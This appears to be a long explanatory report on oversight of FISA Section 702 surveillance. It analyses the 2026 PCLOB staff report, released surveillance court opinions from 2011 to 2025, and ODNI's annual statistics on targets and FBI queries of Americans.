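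Some searches are missing from these figures. Since 2014, one of the FBI's main systems had included a filter that let an agent pick a person from a list of people in contact with a target and read that person's messages. In February 2025 the Justice Department decided that each use of the filter was a query. The FBI had not been recording these uses or requiring approval for them, and nobody can now say how many there were. The staff judged that the risk to privacy had probably been minimal, since the filter almost always narrowed down messages that an earlier search had already returned. That is reasonable with regard to new exposure, but the approval rule was meant to control agents' ability to pick one American out of a long list of results.

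The staff also reported that the NSA's rate of compliance with its targeting rules was at least 99.82 percent between June 2021 and November 2024, and the FBI's at least 99.96 percent. Officials calculate these rates by dividing the number of incidents in a period by the average number of email addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers under surveillance. The NSA's lowest rate therefore means 18 incidents for every 10,000 identifiers, and some of those were late notices or errors in paperwork. The rates are good evidence that the agencies seldom target the wrong people, but they don't measure whether searches of the collected data follow the rules. The NSA's targeting compliance was at least 99.85 percent between December 2018 and May 2021, a period that overlaps with the FBI's improper searches about civil unrest.

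As evidence of the program's value, the staff reported that 63 percent of the articles in the President's daily intelligence brief in 2025 contained Section 702 information from the NSA, up from 59 percent in 2024. These percentages show that analysts use the program constantly, but not how many of the articles they could have written without it. The Board had asked that kind of question about each phone-records case in 2014. The footnote for both figures cites only an NSA review of 2024, so readers cannot trace the 2025 figure to its source.

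### Too few searches, or too many?

The FBI made 7,413 searches for Americans in 2025, down from 57,094 in 2023, though up about a third from 2024. The surveillance court had treated the earlier decline as a gain for privacy. The Board's staff agreed that it was encouraging, but they took "seriously" the concern that agents were avoiding searches they ought to run. Justice Department officials suggested that agents did so because the forms and approvals took time, they were tired of audits, and they feared punishment for honest mistakes. There was also anecdotal evidence that some agents were reading messages by hand to avoid running a search.

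The worry is plausible, because agents who can be punished for bad searches but never for failing to search will skip some good searches. But the evidence is thin. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had systematically studied the decline, and the staff gave no example of a threat that the FBI had missed because an agent held back. They did give an example of a search that helped. In 2023, the FBI stopped a man who had picked out US infrastructure sites to attack, less than a month after agents first identified him and searched for him in the data.

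The FBI made 227 "sensitive" queries in 2024 and 839 in 2025. These are searches that use terms connected with political, media or religious organizations, or with prominent people in them. An FBI lawyer must approve a search about a religious figure, and the deputy director must approve one about a politician or journalist. In a statement, *Wyden Calls for Reforms to FISA Section 702*, Senator Ron Wyden called the increase "a blaring alarm warning of abuses" and said the FBI had refused to explain it. The FBI did give the Board's staff some explanation, though not much. It said it had not formally studied the reasons, but that the likely ones were "significant operational need" and agents' growing familiarity with the rules.

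The count alone doesn't show whether Wyden was right to be alarmed. An agent might search for a senator because foreign hackers have attacked her email account, or because somebody wants to know whom she talks to. The staff wrote that few sensitive queries had broken the rules, but they cited a Justice Department report from March 2025, too early to cover most of that year's searches. They cited the same report to say that the FBI had made no improper searches solely for evidence of a crime since the act passed. The total number of searches solely for evidence of a crime rose from 114 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025, though the 2025 figure may count some of them more than once.

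### A report without a vote

The criticism in April 2026 was mostly about who had written the report. Williams, who had dissented in 2023, was now the board's only member. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union called the report the work of "a single member hostile to civil liberties concerns," and Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report." Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* quotes both.

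The staff had anticipated the objection. They explain in their first footnote that the Board approved the project in December 2024, while it still had a quorum, and that the report met the conditions of a policy the Board had adopted in October 2024 for periods without one. A spokesperson cited the same policy to Nextgov. This fairly answers the charge that the staff had no authority to publish. But the Board had approved only the subject of the review, and the staff acknowledged that no quorum had voted on the findings.

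Parts of the report were unfavorable to the government. The staff wrote that the FBI's systems needed modernizing, and described Justice Department rules that stop members of Congress from taking notes when they attend the surveillance court. On two central questions, though, the staff worried that the government was doing too little surveillance. The first was the missing queries. On the second, they suggested that the agencies might not be checking foreign travelers against Section 702 data as thoroughly as Congress had wanted, though they conceded that the law did not require checking every traveler.

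Supporters of the program found the report persuasive. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy wrote in *A new report on section 702 of FISA* that it left "little doubt" that the administration was carrying out the 2024 reforms in good faith. Bloomberg Government's *Expiring Spy Law Has Key Role in Trump's Daily Brief, Board Says* (2026) led with the 63 percent figure and called the Board independent and bipartisan. Congress designed the Board that way, but with only one member it could not be bipartisan.

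### Why the conclusions changed

New facts explain much of the difference between the 2014 and 2023 reports. In 2014 the Board did not know how often the FBI searched the collected data for information about Americans, and it had not seen the searches about civil unrest. All five members agreed then that the program would be "a relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent," because it could not collect all of an American's communications. The staff quoted this judgment again in 2026. It still holds for collection, but by then the Board had documented that the FBI could misuse the program by searching communications already collected.

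Members of each Board had the same classified files but split because they weighed privacy and speed differently. Medine and Wald wanted court approval years before anyone had reported the civil-unrest searches, while Williams and DiZinno opposed it even after reading about them.

The law changed between 2023 and 2026, and the staff had new rules and audits to assess. I would still expect a different report from the old majority, judging by what they already knew.

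When the board's majority recommended court approval in 2023, the FBI had already changed its systems, and its yearly searches for Americans had fallen from millions to about 119,000. Better compliance figures alone would therefore probably not have changed the majority's position. Williams, meanwhile, had opposed court approval even when the violations were recent. This suggests that the change in membership explains most of the shift in tone after 2023. The scope of the later review explains some of the rest, because the staff examined only what had changed since the previous report and did not reopen the constitutional question.

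### What a reader without a clearance can check

The legal arguments are the easiest part to check because the statute and many of the court rulings are public. Readers can also check some of the numbers against their sources, since the staff took their targeting rates from the government's published compliance assessments and their query compliance rate from a report by the Justice Department's inspector general. For much of the rest, including the increase in sensitive queries, the footnotes cite correspondence or phone calls with the agencies, which outsiders cannot check.

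The success stories are even harder to verify. ODNI supplied many of the 2026 examples in a document of "vignettes" written for the Board. One describes a plot against a concert in Europe. Eddington lists a plot against a Taylor Swift concert in Vienna among the cases the CIA has publicized, so readers can confirm that a foiled plot existed, but not what Section 702 contributed. He argues that nobody can independently verify claims about attacks that remain classified. Even the sympathetic writer at The Volokh Conspiracy doubted that the public had "enough facts to debate" the rules for vetting travelers.

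Eddington and the staff also disagree about what happened to the FBI's internal audit office. Eddington writes that FBI Director Kash Patel disbanded it in May 2025 and gave its work to a division that mainly investigates misconduct by agents. The staff, citing a phone call with the FBI and the Justice Department, wrote that the office had moved to that division with its function and its team of seven auditors unchanged. An outsider can confirm the move, but not whether the auditors still do the same job.

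Dissents gave readers of the first two reports some protection, because a member who had seen the same files could point out, within the limits of classification, what the others had left out or exaggerated. In 2026 the board had no second member to do this. Wyden, who can read classified material, partly filled the gap. He complained that the new report omitted a secret legal interpretation affecting Americans' privacy, which the 2023 report's classified annex had covered. The public cannot judge how much the omission matters, because the interpretation is still secret.

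A more serious gap is that the staff's public report does not mention a classified opinion the surveillance court issued on March 17, 2026, sixteen days before the report came out. According to a letter from Ron Wyden's office, the court had found "major compliance problems" that bore directly on Americans' constitutional rights. Demand Progress' *Intelligence Court Finds Failures to Follow FISA Rules* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the court nonetheless moved to renew the program for another year. The staff had reviewed the procedures the court approved in 2025. The new ruling may concern matters they did not examine, so it does not prove their compliance figures wrong. But someone who read the report in early April would have had a more favorable view of the program's compliance than the court did.

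Senators wrote that they expected the government to publish the opinion within 15 days, according to a release from Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*. When Wyden pressed the issue on the Senate floor on April 30, the intelligence committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, warned of "consequences" for distorting classified material, The Intercept (2026) reported. In a June letter, Wyden (2026) still called the opinion secret and urged other senators to read his classified description of it in a secure Senate office.

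## What do released surveillance court opinions show?

To get the surveillance court's yearly approval for Section 702, the government had to report which rules its agencies had broken. The public can now read many of the court's opinions on these yearly certifications, with parts blacked out. The opinions describe the program's failures in more detail than the agencies' announcements do, although the judges learned of most of them from the government.

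### From ruling to release

Since the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* has required the Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the Attorney General, to publish every surveillance court opinion that contains a significant interpretation of law. A redacted version is enough, and the Director can withhold an opinion completely to protect national security. In that case, the Attorney General must write an unclassified summary, marked as not part of the court's opinion, for the Director to publish.

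The opinion of March 18, 2025 went through the usual steps. The Justice Department sent the classified text to committees of Congress within 45 days, and ODNI gave it to the Board. ODNI then consulted the Justice Department, the FBI, the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center about which passages could damage national security if published. The agencies whose conduct the judge had examined therefore helped decide how much of the opinion the public could read. According to ODNI (2025), the reviewers also checked that no redaction was meant to hide a violation of the law or spare an agency embarrassment. ODNI published the redacted opinion on September 12, along with the procedures the court had approved.

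For almost nine years, the law set no deadline for the review. In April 2024, Congress required officials to finish it within 180 days of starting. The law does not say when they must start, so an opinion could stay secret for longer than 180 days without anyone missing the deadline. The 2025 opinion came out 178 days after the ruling, so it would have met even a 180-day limit that ran from the ruling.

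| Certification opinion issued | Released | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| October 3, 2011 | August 21, 2013 | 688 days |
| November 6, 2015 | April 15, 2016 | 161 days |
| April 26, 2017 | May 11, 2017 | 15 days |
| October 18, 2018 | October 8, 2019 | 355 days |
| November 18, 2020 | April 26, 2021 | 159 days |
| April 21, 2022 | May 19, 2023 | 393 days |
| April 11, 2023 | July 21, 2023 | 101 days |
| March 18, 2025 | September 12, 2025 | 178 days |

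The three longest delays all involved opinions with embarrassing findings, but the 2017 opinion was just as embarrassing and came out in about two weeks. By then the NSA had changed the program, so the government could announce the problem and the remedy together. Part of the delay in 2018 and 2019 occurred because the government was appealing the ruling. The long delays therefore may not mean that officials hold back bad news.

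### Lawsuits over the court's papers

The 2015 duty covers the court's opinions, and many related documents have been released under the Freedom of Information Act. The New York Times sued for the files behind the 2011 opinion, and *NSA Declassifies Internet Surveillance Files from 2011 Case* (Savage, 2017) published the third batch. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an archive of court cases, describes government briefs and a hearing transcript released this way. These let readers compare what the government argued with what the judge accepted. Suits by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation produced other filings and rulings. Agencies can still withhold properly classified facts in such suits, so the suits mainly help the public get documents that agencies could have released earlier.

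The ACLU also claimed a First Amendment right to read the court's major opinions, arguing that the public's right of access to most criminal trials extends to rulings on surveillance law. The judges first disagreed about whether the ACLU could bring the claim. *Amicus Appendix* (Donohue, 2018) reproduces the full court's November 2017 opinion and the dissent. That disagreement led the court to put the question to its review court, the small appeals court above it. The ACLU won on that preliminary point.

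The ACLU lost its main request for access to the surveillance court's opinions in February 2020. Courts usually recognize a right of access when a type of proceeding has traditionally been open and openness helps it work well. The surveillance court had always worked in secret, and the judge concluded that a right of access would do more harm than good. The review court then held that it had no power to hear the ACLU's appeal. In November 2021 the Supreme Court declined to take up a related case, with Justices Neil Gorsuch and Sonia Sotomayor dissenting. The public's access therefore depends on statutes, which Congress can change, and on the executive branch's willingness to carry them out.

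### Outside advisers

The USA FREEDOM Act also requires the court to use outside advisers on new or significant legal questions. In the 2025 case, the judge asked two lawyers, Amy Jeffress and Winston Kirby Mayo, about intelligence on international drug trafficking, a category Congress added in 2024. The lawyers filed a brief, and the government answered it. The lawyers accepted that the procedures were lawful under the court's earlier rulings.

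The same two lawyers had just advised on a separate certification devoted to drugs, and in February 2025 the court rejected some of its procedures. The government can collect a foreigner's messages if they merely relate to fighting the drug trade, but a search for an American has to be reasonably likely to find information *necessary* to that purpose. The judge found that the procedures did not explain this difference to the people running searches. ODNI also reported a January 2025 case in which the court appointed an adviser and then refused a surveillance application because the government had not shown probable cause.

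None of this proves that the advisers changed the outcome, since judges also find weaknesses by themselves. But the court did not appoint an adviser in 2017, when it had to work out a technically difficult failure. emptywheel, a blog that follows surveillance law closely, argued that the judge had disregarded a clear legal requirement and had badly needed the help.

### Ten transactions in a sample of 50,440

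On May 2, 2011, the government sent the court a letter headed "Clarification" about upstream collection, the interception of messages in transit. It disclosed that the NSA was collecting whole "transactions," which can bundle many messages together, as when an email service sends a user a page of the inbox. If one message in the bundle mentioned a target's address, the NSA got them all. The court had believed that the NSA was picking out individual messages to, from or about its targets. The NSA had been collecting transactions since before the court first approved Section 702 surveillance in 2008.

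Judge John Bates wanted to know how many messages between people inside the United States the NSA was collecting. The law forbids collecting such messages intentionally when the NSA knows where everyone is. The NSA had its staff examine a random sample by hand, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 3, 2011, gives the results in enough detail for a reader to redo the calculation:

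- The NSA had collected about 13.25 million transactions in six months. The sample contained 50,440.
- About a tenth of the sample, or 5,081 transactions, held more than one message. Ten of these included a purely domestic message. The NSA estimated from this that it collected between 2,000 and 10,000 such transactions a year.
- The NSA had not checked the transactions that held a single message. It told the court only that domestic messages should be no more common among them, which means at most 10 in 5,081, or 0.197 percent.
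- There were about 11.9 million single-message transactions, and 0.197 percent of them is roughly 23,000 in six months, or 46,000 a year.

Bates concluded that the NSA was probably collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. The figure is uncertain. It rests on ten transactions, and most of it is an upper limit that the court calculated because the NSA had offered no estimate. The true number could be somewhat higher, because the NSA could not tell whether another 224 transactions in the sample contained domestic messages. The NSA asked Bates to presume that none of them did. He agreed that there were probably few, but would not assume there were none.

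The government answered that the NSA had not collected the domestic messages intentionally, since its filters had failed to keep them out. Bates replied that the equipment was working as designed. The government also said the messages were a tiny share of some 26.5 million transactions a year. Bates accepted this, but thought tens of thousands of private messages was still a very large number.

Bates found that the NSA's targeting procedures met the statute, because its equipment often could not tell the messages in a bundle apart as it collected them. But he ruled that the way the NSA handled the bundles afterwards violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment. An analyst who used one message from a bundle did not have to check whether the others belonged to Americans, and the NSA could keep the whole bundle for five years or more. Bates gave the government thirty days to fix the problem or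 stop collecting the bundles in question.

The government submitted new rules by the end of October. The NSA would keep the riskiest transactions separate until specially trained analysts released them, delete any purely domestic message it recognized, and keep upstream data for two years instead of five. The court approved these rules on November 30, and collection continued throughout. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2012) adds that the NSA later deleted the older upstream data it could identify and restricted the use of reports that might have relied on unlawfully collected messages, though the number of reports is redacted.

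In a footnote, Bates wrote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major collection program. One earlier case involved the bulk collection of phone records. The court had learned in 2009 that NSA analysts were routinely breaking the rule about which numbers they could use in searches. Wittes and Bateman (2013), discussing the newly released files in *The NSA Documents, Part II* the day after they came out, expected Bates's opinion to get most of the attention, "and rightly so." Until then officials had defended the surveillance partly by saying that judges supervised it, but Bates had written that the government repeatedly misinformed the court.

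### An institutional "lack of candor"

The rules that followed the 2011 case barred NSA analysts from searching upstream data for Americans, because the data contained so many unrelated messages. On October 24, 2016, the government told the court that analysts had been running such searches anyway, and much more often than it had disclosed. Judge Rosemary Collyer was due to rule on that year's certifications two days later.

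Collyer held a hearing instead. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, she blamed the late disclosure on an institutional "lack of candor." The NSA's inspector general had already written a report, dated January 7, 2016, on the agency's compliance with Section 702. emptywheel's *NSA’s Unsatisfying Response to Rosemary Collyer’s “Lack of Candor” Accusations* recounts a later Senate hearing where an NSA lawyer, Paul Morris, had to explain why the court did not hear about the prohibited searches for ten months.

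In January 2017 the government sent Collyer an account of the causes and some possible solutions. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017) records that she was not satisfied with either. She extended her deadline twice, while the previous year's certifications stayed in force and the NSA kept collecting. In March the government proposed a much larger change, under which the NSA would stop collecting messages that merely mentioned a target and would delete most of the upstream data it already held. Collyer approved the program on these terms on April 26.

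This was a real concession, since it ended the form of upstream collection that had caused the most trouble. In return, Collyer let the NSA lift restrictions on searching upstream data for information about Americans, because the problematic messages were gone. Some searches that broke the rules in 2016 would have been allowed under the new ones, so a later fall in violations would not by itself show that analysts had become more careful.

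### The FBI's searches

The next opinions dealt mainly with the FBI. In October 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2018) found that the FBI's search procedures, as agents used them, violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment. In March 2017, for example, the FBI had run more than 70,000 searches connected with security reviews of people who needed access to its buildings. The FBI had no particular reason to think that searching for these people's names would return foreign intelligence.

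The government appealed to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which ruled in 2019 that the law required the FBI's records to distinguish searches for Americans from other searches (*In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certifications 2018*). The FBI had not been doing this, which made it hard for anyone to check how it treated Americans.

The opinion of April 21, 2022 contained the most notorious figure. The Justice Department had found that the FBI made more than 278,000 improper searches, chiefly in 2020 and 2021. The court called the FBI's violations "persistent and widespread." Among the people the FBI had searched for were:

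- more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, which the analyst said was a target of foreign influence. The Justice Department found sufficient ties to foreign influence for only eight of the names and other identifiers used.
- 133 people arrested during the protests after the murder of George Floyd in 2020.
- people connected with groups suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, in more than 20,000 searches.

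The total of 278,000 searches is a poor guide to how many agents broke the rules, because one analyst ran the searches for the donors, about 7 percent of the total, in a single batch. The individual cases are more worrying because they involve donors and protesters, whom a government might want to watch for political reasons. Senior FBI officials attributed the Capitol searches to confusion about the standard. The FBI had also defended its searches for the arrested protesters as proper until the Justice Department disagreed.

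The FBI had already started to change its systems by the time of the ruling. Its search tool had included Section 702 data by default, so an agent could search it unintentionally during a routine check. From the summer of 2021, agents had to choose to include that data. FBI lawyers had to approve any batch of more than 100 search terms, and in 2023 the FBI extended this rule to every batch.

These changes prevented many accidental searches, but some improper searches continued. The court's next certification opinion, from April 2023, described an analyst who searched in June 2022 for the last names of a US senator and a state senator without narrowing the search. That October, another employee ran a search using the Social Security number of a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief's alleged civil rights violations. The FBI informed the US senator, but not the state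 senator or the judge. Blakeway-Phillips (2025) summarizes the April 2024 opinion, in which the court noted that the government had reported no more suspicionless searches on the scale of 2018, though some FBI staff were still repeatedly misapplying the standard.

### March 2025: better searches, and some that nobody counted

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) reports encouraging figures about the FBI. The Justice Department reviewed 19,364 searches in 17 field divisions and found that 171, or 0.9 percent, did not meet the standard. The error rates in the court's three previous opinions were 1.8, 4.2 and 1.1 percent. Separate audits of 4,732 searches for Americans found 31 violations. One division in the Justice Department's review did much worse than average, with 46 improper searches out of 396, but the public version of the opinion does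 not name it.

These figures exclude searches that agents made with the filter tool for picking out a target's contacts. The court had heard about the tool by September 2024 and demanded to know whether using it counted as searching. The Justice Department answered in February 2025 that it did. The FBI switched the tool off, and the government confirmed this in a letter dated eight days before the ruling.

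The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) concludes that the FBI's reported improvement in 2024 can't be taken at face value, because the search count and the compliance rate are both incomplete. It adds that, according to press reports about the court's still-secret ruling of March 2026, the FBI, NSA and CIA kept using similar tools. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told The American Prospect (2026) that the people on the lists were ones whose information "had already been pulled from the bigger pile." That may limit the harm, but the Brennan Center is right about the statistics, because an error rate for audited searches doesn't measure errors in searches the auditors never saw.

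The opinion also contains several problems that had nothing to do with the filter:

- A coding error in a November 2020 software update stopped an FBI system from deleting old emails and chats that had no attachments. The FBI wrongly kept about 72 million items, from Section 702 and other FISA surveillance. Its staff opened 130,514 of them after the deletion date and passed on information from them 193 times.
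- The NSA is supposed to report within five business days when a target turns out to be in the United States or to be an American. It switched to a new reporting system in August 2024, and late reports rose from 63 in one three-month period to 889 in the next.
- One NSA system automatically searched Section 702 data using identifiers that the agency had chosen under a presidential order with a broader definition of foreign intelligence. The government told the court that its internal policies made these searches compliant anyway. The judge did not think the evidence fully supported this and ordered a further explanation.

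The judge still approved the program but required a long list of reports by set dates, as the court has usually done. The government answers the court's questions because the court can refuse approval, but even when Bates refused part of the program in 2011, he gave the government time to fix it.

### Opinions compared with official summaries

In a press release summarizing the 2025 opinion, issued the day the opinion was released, ODNI accurately reported that the court had considered "issues of non-compliance" and that the FBI's reforms seemed to be improving its record on searches. But ODNI did not mention the filter tool, the 72 million items or the late reports from the NSA.

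ODNI's announcement of the 2017 opinion, *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications* (2017), was more forthcoming. It explained the prohibited searches and quoted Collyer's view that they raised "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue." But it described the searches as inadvertent and said that the court had "expressed concern" about how the government had reported them. It did not mention that the judge had accused the government of a lack of candor.

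An opinion is better evidence than an agency's own summary because the judge who writes it does not work for the agency and has to explain the decision. The judge also relies on written admissions, which are more credible than an agency's praise for itself because an agency has little reason to invent violations. Where the reasoning includes the underlying numbers, as in 2011, outsiders can see how much of a conclusion comes from measurement and how much from assumption. When the government withholds an opinion, the law allows the Attorney General to provide a summary instead. That summary would offer much less of this evidence, because it has to explain the court's interpretation of the law but not the violations the court discussed.

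### What the judges and the public could not see

ExposeFacts' *Institutional Lack of Candor*, a critical account of the court's record, points out that the court has no independent means of checking compliance. In 2011, 2016 and 2025, the judges learned what had gone wrong from the government, and the count of 278,000 searches came from the Justice Department. Once a judge knows about a problem, the court can question the government persistently. Bates's demands led the NSA to examine 50,440 transactions by hand. But he could not ask about bundled messages until the government told him they existed, after three years of certifications.

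For this reason the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court holds the government to a "heightened duty of candor." It used those words in *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC*, which dealt with ordinary FISA surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications the court had approved to monitor Page. The inspector general could examine the FBI's files and interview its staff, whereas the judges had mostly seen what the FBI chose to put in the applications. A published opinion with no violations in it may therefore mean that an agency followed the rules, or that nobody reported a violation to the court.

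Redactions are the other main weakness. The 2017 opinion described improper searches as "widespread," but Lawfare noted that the public version left out how many there were, how many analysts made them and how many Americans' identifiers they used. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a few careless analysts or a large part of the agency was responsible.

Some redactions are hard to justify as protecting secrets. In 2017 the government released more papers from the 2011 case, and emptywheel's *The Reclassification of Details on the 2011 Upstream Fight* (2017) compared them with the opinion the government had published four years earlier. Officials had blacked out dates and passages that anyone could already read in the opinion. They may have been careless rather than trying to hide anything, but a redacted fact is not necessarily still secret.

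ODNI's stated practice is to release the court's legal analysis and withhold sensitive facts about targets, techniques and technology. This works well when a judge is deciding what a word in a statute means, but badly under the Fourth Amendment, where the lawfulness of a search depends on the circumstances. For example, the 2025 opinion has a section on "user activity monitoring," the records agencies keep of what employees do on their computers, which can capture raw Section 702 data. About three pages of that section are almost entirely blank. After the blank pages, readers can see that the FBI had not given the required training to staff with access to these records, and that the judge still found the agencies' practices lawful because the amount of Section 702 data involved was probably small.

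## What do the annual surveillance statistics count?

ODNI has published annual figures since 2014 on how often the government used its surveillance powers. The thirteenth annual statistical report came out on April 1, 2026 and covers 2025. ODNI counted 349,823 targets under Section 702 that year and 7,413 FBI searches for Americans. Neither figure is a number of people, and the second leaves out searches that the FBI never recorded.

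### Orders, targets and queries

Since the USA FREEDOM Act made the report compulsory in 2015, Congress has twice lengthened the list of required figures, in 2018 and 2024. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) covers national security letters and six other subjects:

| Subject | Main figures for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Surveillance and searches that need probable cause | 606 targets, 49 of them U.S. persons |
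| Section 702 | 3 orders, 349,823 targets |
| Records of whom a target contacted, without the contents | 1 target, 19,484 phone numbers and email addresses |
| Business records | 3 targets, 268,369 phone numbers and email addresses |
| Use of FISA evidence in criminal cases | 6 cases, none involving Section 702 |
| Requests to learn an American's name that an intelligence report had hidden | 14,174 requests, with one agency's figures missing |

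Many of the annual statistics are what the law calls a "good faith estimate." To estimate the number of Section 702 targets, the agencies count each phone number or email address they use to collect messages as a separate target until they learn that two belong to the same user. A man with three email accounts may count as three targets. ODNI prefers this method because it reduces the risk of understating how many people the government targets. But a target can be a group or a foreign power, so a single target may represent many people.

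An order is a ruling by the surveillance court that grants or denies an application. A renewal counts as a new order, but an amendment that adds a newly discovered account does not. Under Section 702, the number of orders does not show how much surveillance took place, because one order can cover every target. The court issued no Section 702 orders in 2021, when it was still reviewing that year's application, but the previous year's order stayed in force and the government had 232,432 targets. The federal courts' administrative office publishes its own count, which treats each certification as a separate order, so the two official totals can differ for the same rulings.

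The rules for counting queries are more complicated. Suppose analysts run six searches for Americans, using three email addresses. If they search the contents of messages, ODNI reports three, because it counts the search terms. If NSA analysts search only the accompanying data, such as who wrote to whom, ODNI reports six, because it counts each search. For content searches, the NSA counts every term its lawyers have approved, including terms nobody used. A "U.S. person" can be a company, and the agencies presume a nationality when they do not know it.

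Mistakes in these statistics can also go unnoticed for years. In 2022 the NSA discovered that it had miscounted its approved terms for five years in a row. ODNI had published a 2018 total of 9,707 for all the agencies except the FBI, and the corrected total was 13,892.

### The growth in targets

| Year | Section 702 targets |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 89,138 |
| 2014 | 92,707 |
| 2015 | 94,368 |
| 2016 | 106,469 |
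| 2017 | 129,080 |
| 2018 | 164,770 |
| 2019 | 204,968 |
| 2020 | 202,723 |
| 2021 | 232,432 |
| 2022 | 246,073 |
| 2023 | 268,590 |
| 2024 | 291,824 |
| 2025 | 349,823 |

The number of targets has almost quadrupled since 2013. It has fallen only once, in 2020, a drop that ODNI attributes partly to the pandemic. In 2025 the government added about 58,000 targets, more than in any other year of the series and two and a half times as many as in 2024. ODNI describes this latest increase as in line with earlier ones, which is fair only in percentage terms: the 20 percent rise was smaller than those of 2018 and 2019.

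ODNI gives general reasons why its figures change, such as world events, new priorities and changes in technology, but says it often cannot reveal the specific ones. One publicly known reason for the increase may be a new certification for intelligence on the international drug trade, which the surveillance court approved in April 2025. ODNI does not break down the targets by certification, so readers cannot tell how much of the increase comes from targeting drug traffickers.

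### From 3.4 million searches to 7,413

The law originally exempted the FBI from reporting its searches for Americans. The surveillance court ordered the FBI to start counting them in November 2020, and ODNI voluntarily began publishing the results in 2022. The government could therefore lawfully have withheld the most notorious number in the series, up to 3.4 million searches in the year to November 2021. Congress ended the exemption in 2024.

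In *FBI Warrantless Searches of U.S. Persons under FISA Over-Reported* (2022), the law firm Wiley objected to the headlines about that number. The following year the FBI switched from counting every search to counting each search term once, however many agents had used it. It also recalculated the figures for two earlier years, so readers can separate the effect of the new method from a real decline.

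| Year to November | Counting every search | Counting each term once |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,324,057 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 3,394,053 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 204,090 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | – | 57,094 |
| 2024 | – | 5,518 |
| 2025 | – | 7,413 |

The headline figure fell by about 3.39 million between 2021 and 2025. A rough division looks like this:

- The new counting method removed about 430,000 searches, or 13 percent of the fall.
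- About 1.9 million, or 56 percent, belonged to a single investigation in early 2021, when the FBI checked possible victims of foreign hackers.
- The remaining 1.1 million or so, 31 percent, came from changes in the FBI's systems and in its agents' behavior.

The division is approximate, partly because some of the searches about hacking victims may also have been duplicates. The number of searches in that investigation is also uncertain, but ODNI's figure of 1.9 million seems more likely than the higher one the Board's staff gave later. The staff attributed almost all of 3.2 million searches in the first half of 2021 to one employee working on the investigation, which would mean that the rest of the FBI hardly searched for Americans in those months, after more than a million searches the year before.

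Because 2021 was so unusual, 2020 is a better starting point. Counting each term once, the FBI's searches fell by 86 percent between 2020 and 2022. The main cause was probably a settings change in the summer of 2021 that stopped searches from including Section 702 data by default. ODNI reported that the monthly average dropped substantially after the change. But the FBI also issued new guidance that November and began compulsory training in December, and we can't tell from the published figures how much of the fall was due to these steps rather than the new settings.

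The later drop, from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, had more to do with agents' behavior. They had become much less willing to use "batch jobs," which run many searches at once. If one term in a batch of fifty concerns an American, the FBI counts all fifty as searches for Americans, so giving up a few large batches can remove thousands of searches from the total. Quarterly figures in the surveillance court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) show 153 approved batch jobs in nine months of 2022, 62 in the year to November 2023 and 13 in the year after that. In April 2024 Congress also required advance approval for nearly every search for an American. ODNI attributes the drop to tighter controls and "individual caution."

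The government's leaflet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* advertises a 94 percent drop in FBI searches between 2022 and 2025. The FBI calculated both of those figures in the same way, whereas many accounts compare figures calculated differently. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article in favor of requiring warrants, attributes the fall from about 200,000 to 57,094 to the new counting method, but the method explains only the step from 204,090 to 119,383. The rest of the fall came from the FBI recording fewer searches. The article also treats the new figure as roughly the number of Americans involved. ODNI warns against this because one person can have a name, a passport number and several email addresses, each of which counts as a term.

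Even the small rise in 2025 has caused confusion. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that searches had "increased slightly," although they had risen 34 percent. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) gave the size of the increase correctly but described the two totals, which each cover twelve months, as figures for December 2024 and November 2025.

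The newest report gives some information about whom the FBI searches for. Of the terms it used in 2025, 3,934 concerned subjects or targets of FBI investigations, and 786 were used mainly to protect the person concerned. About 2,700 fall in neither group, some of them because the FBI only began recording the purpose of searches in January, a month into the reporting year. Searches made solely for evidence of a crime rose from 113 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025. ODNI says the FBI ran all 1,081 to meet its duties in court cases, such as finding evidence that might help a defendant. FBI staff opened the results of 245.

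### Searches that nobody logged

The published totals leave out searches that FBI agents made with a filter for picking out a target's contacts. The filter showed how often each contact appeared, and an agent could select a name without typing a search term. The Justice Department eventually concluded that selecting a name used that person's account as a search term and did not just sort results already on the screen. It told the surveillance court that it had no historical data to check whether these searches had followed the rules.

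The Brennan Center (2026) calls the published totals an undercount, which must be right because adding the missing searches could only raise them. The FBI switched the tool off a few months into the 2025 reporting year, so the gap affects the totals for both 2024 and 2025.

It is harder to tell whether the decline itself is real. The earlier totals may also be too low, because nobody knows how much agents used the filter in those years. If agents had made 50,000 filter searches every year, a purely illustrative figure, the total would have fallen from about 169,000 in 2022 to about 56,000 in 2024, a drop of 67 percent instead of the published 95 percent. If agents increasingly turned to the filter because ordinary searches had come to require so much paperwork, the real drop would be smaller still. If they rarely used it, the published trend is about right.

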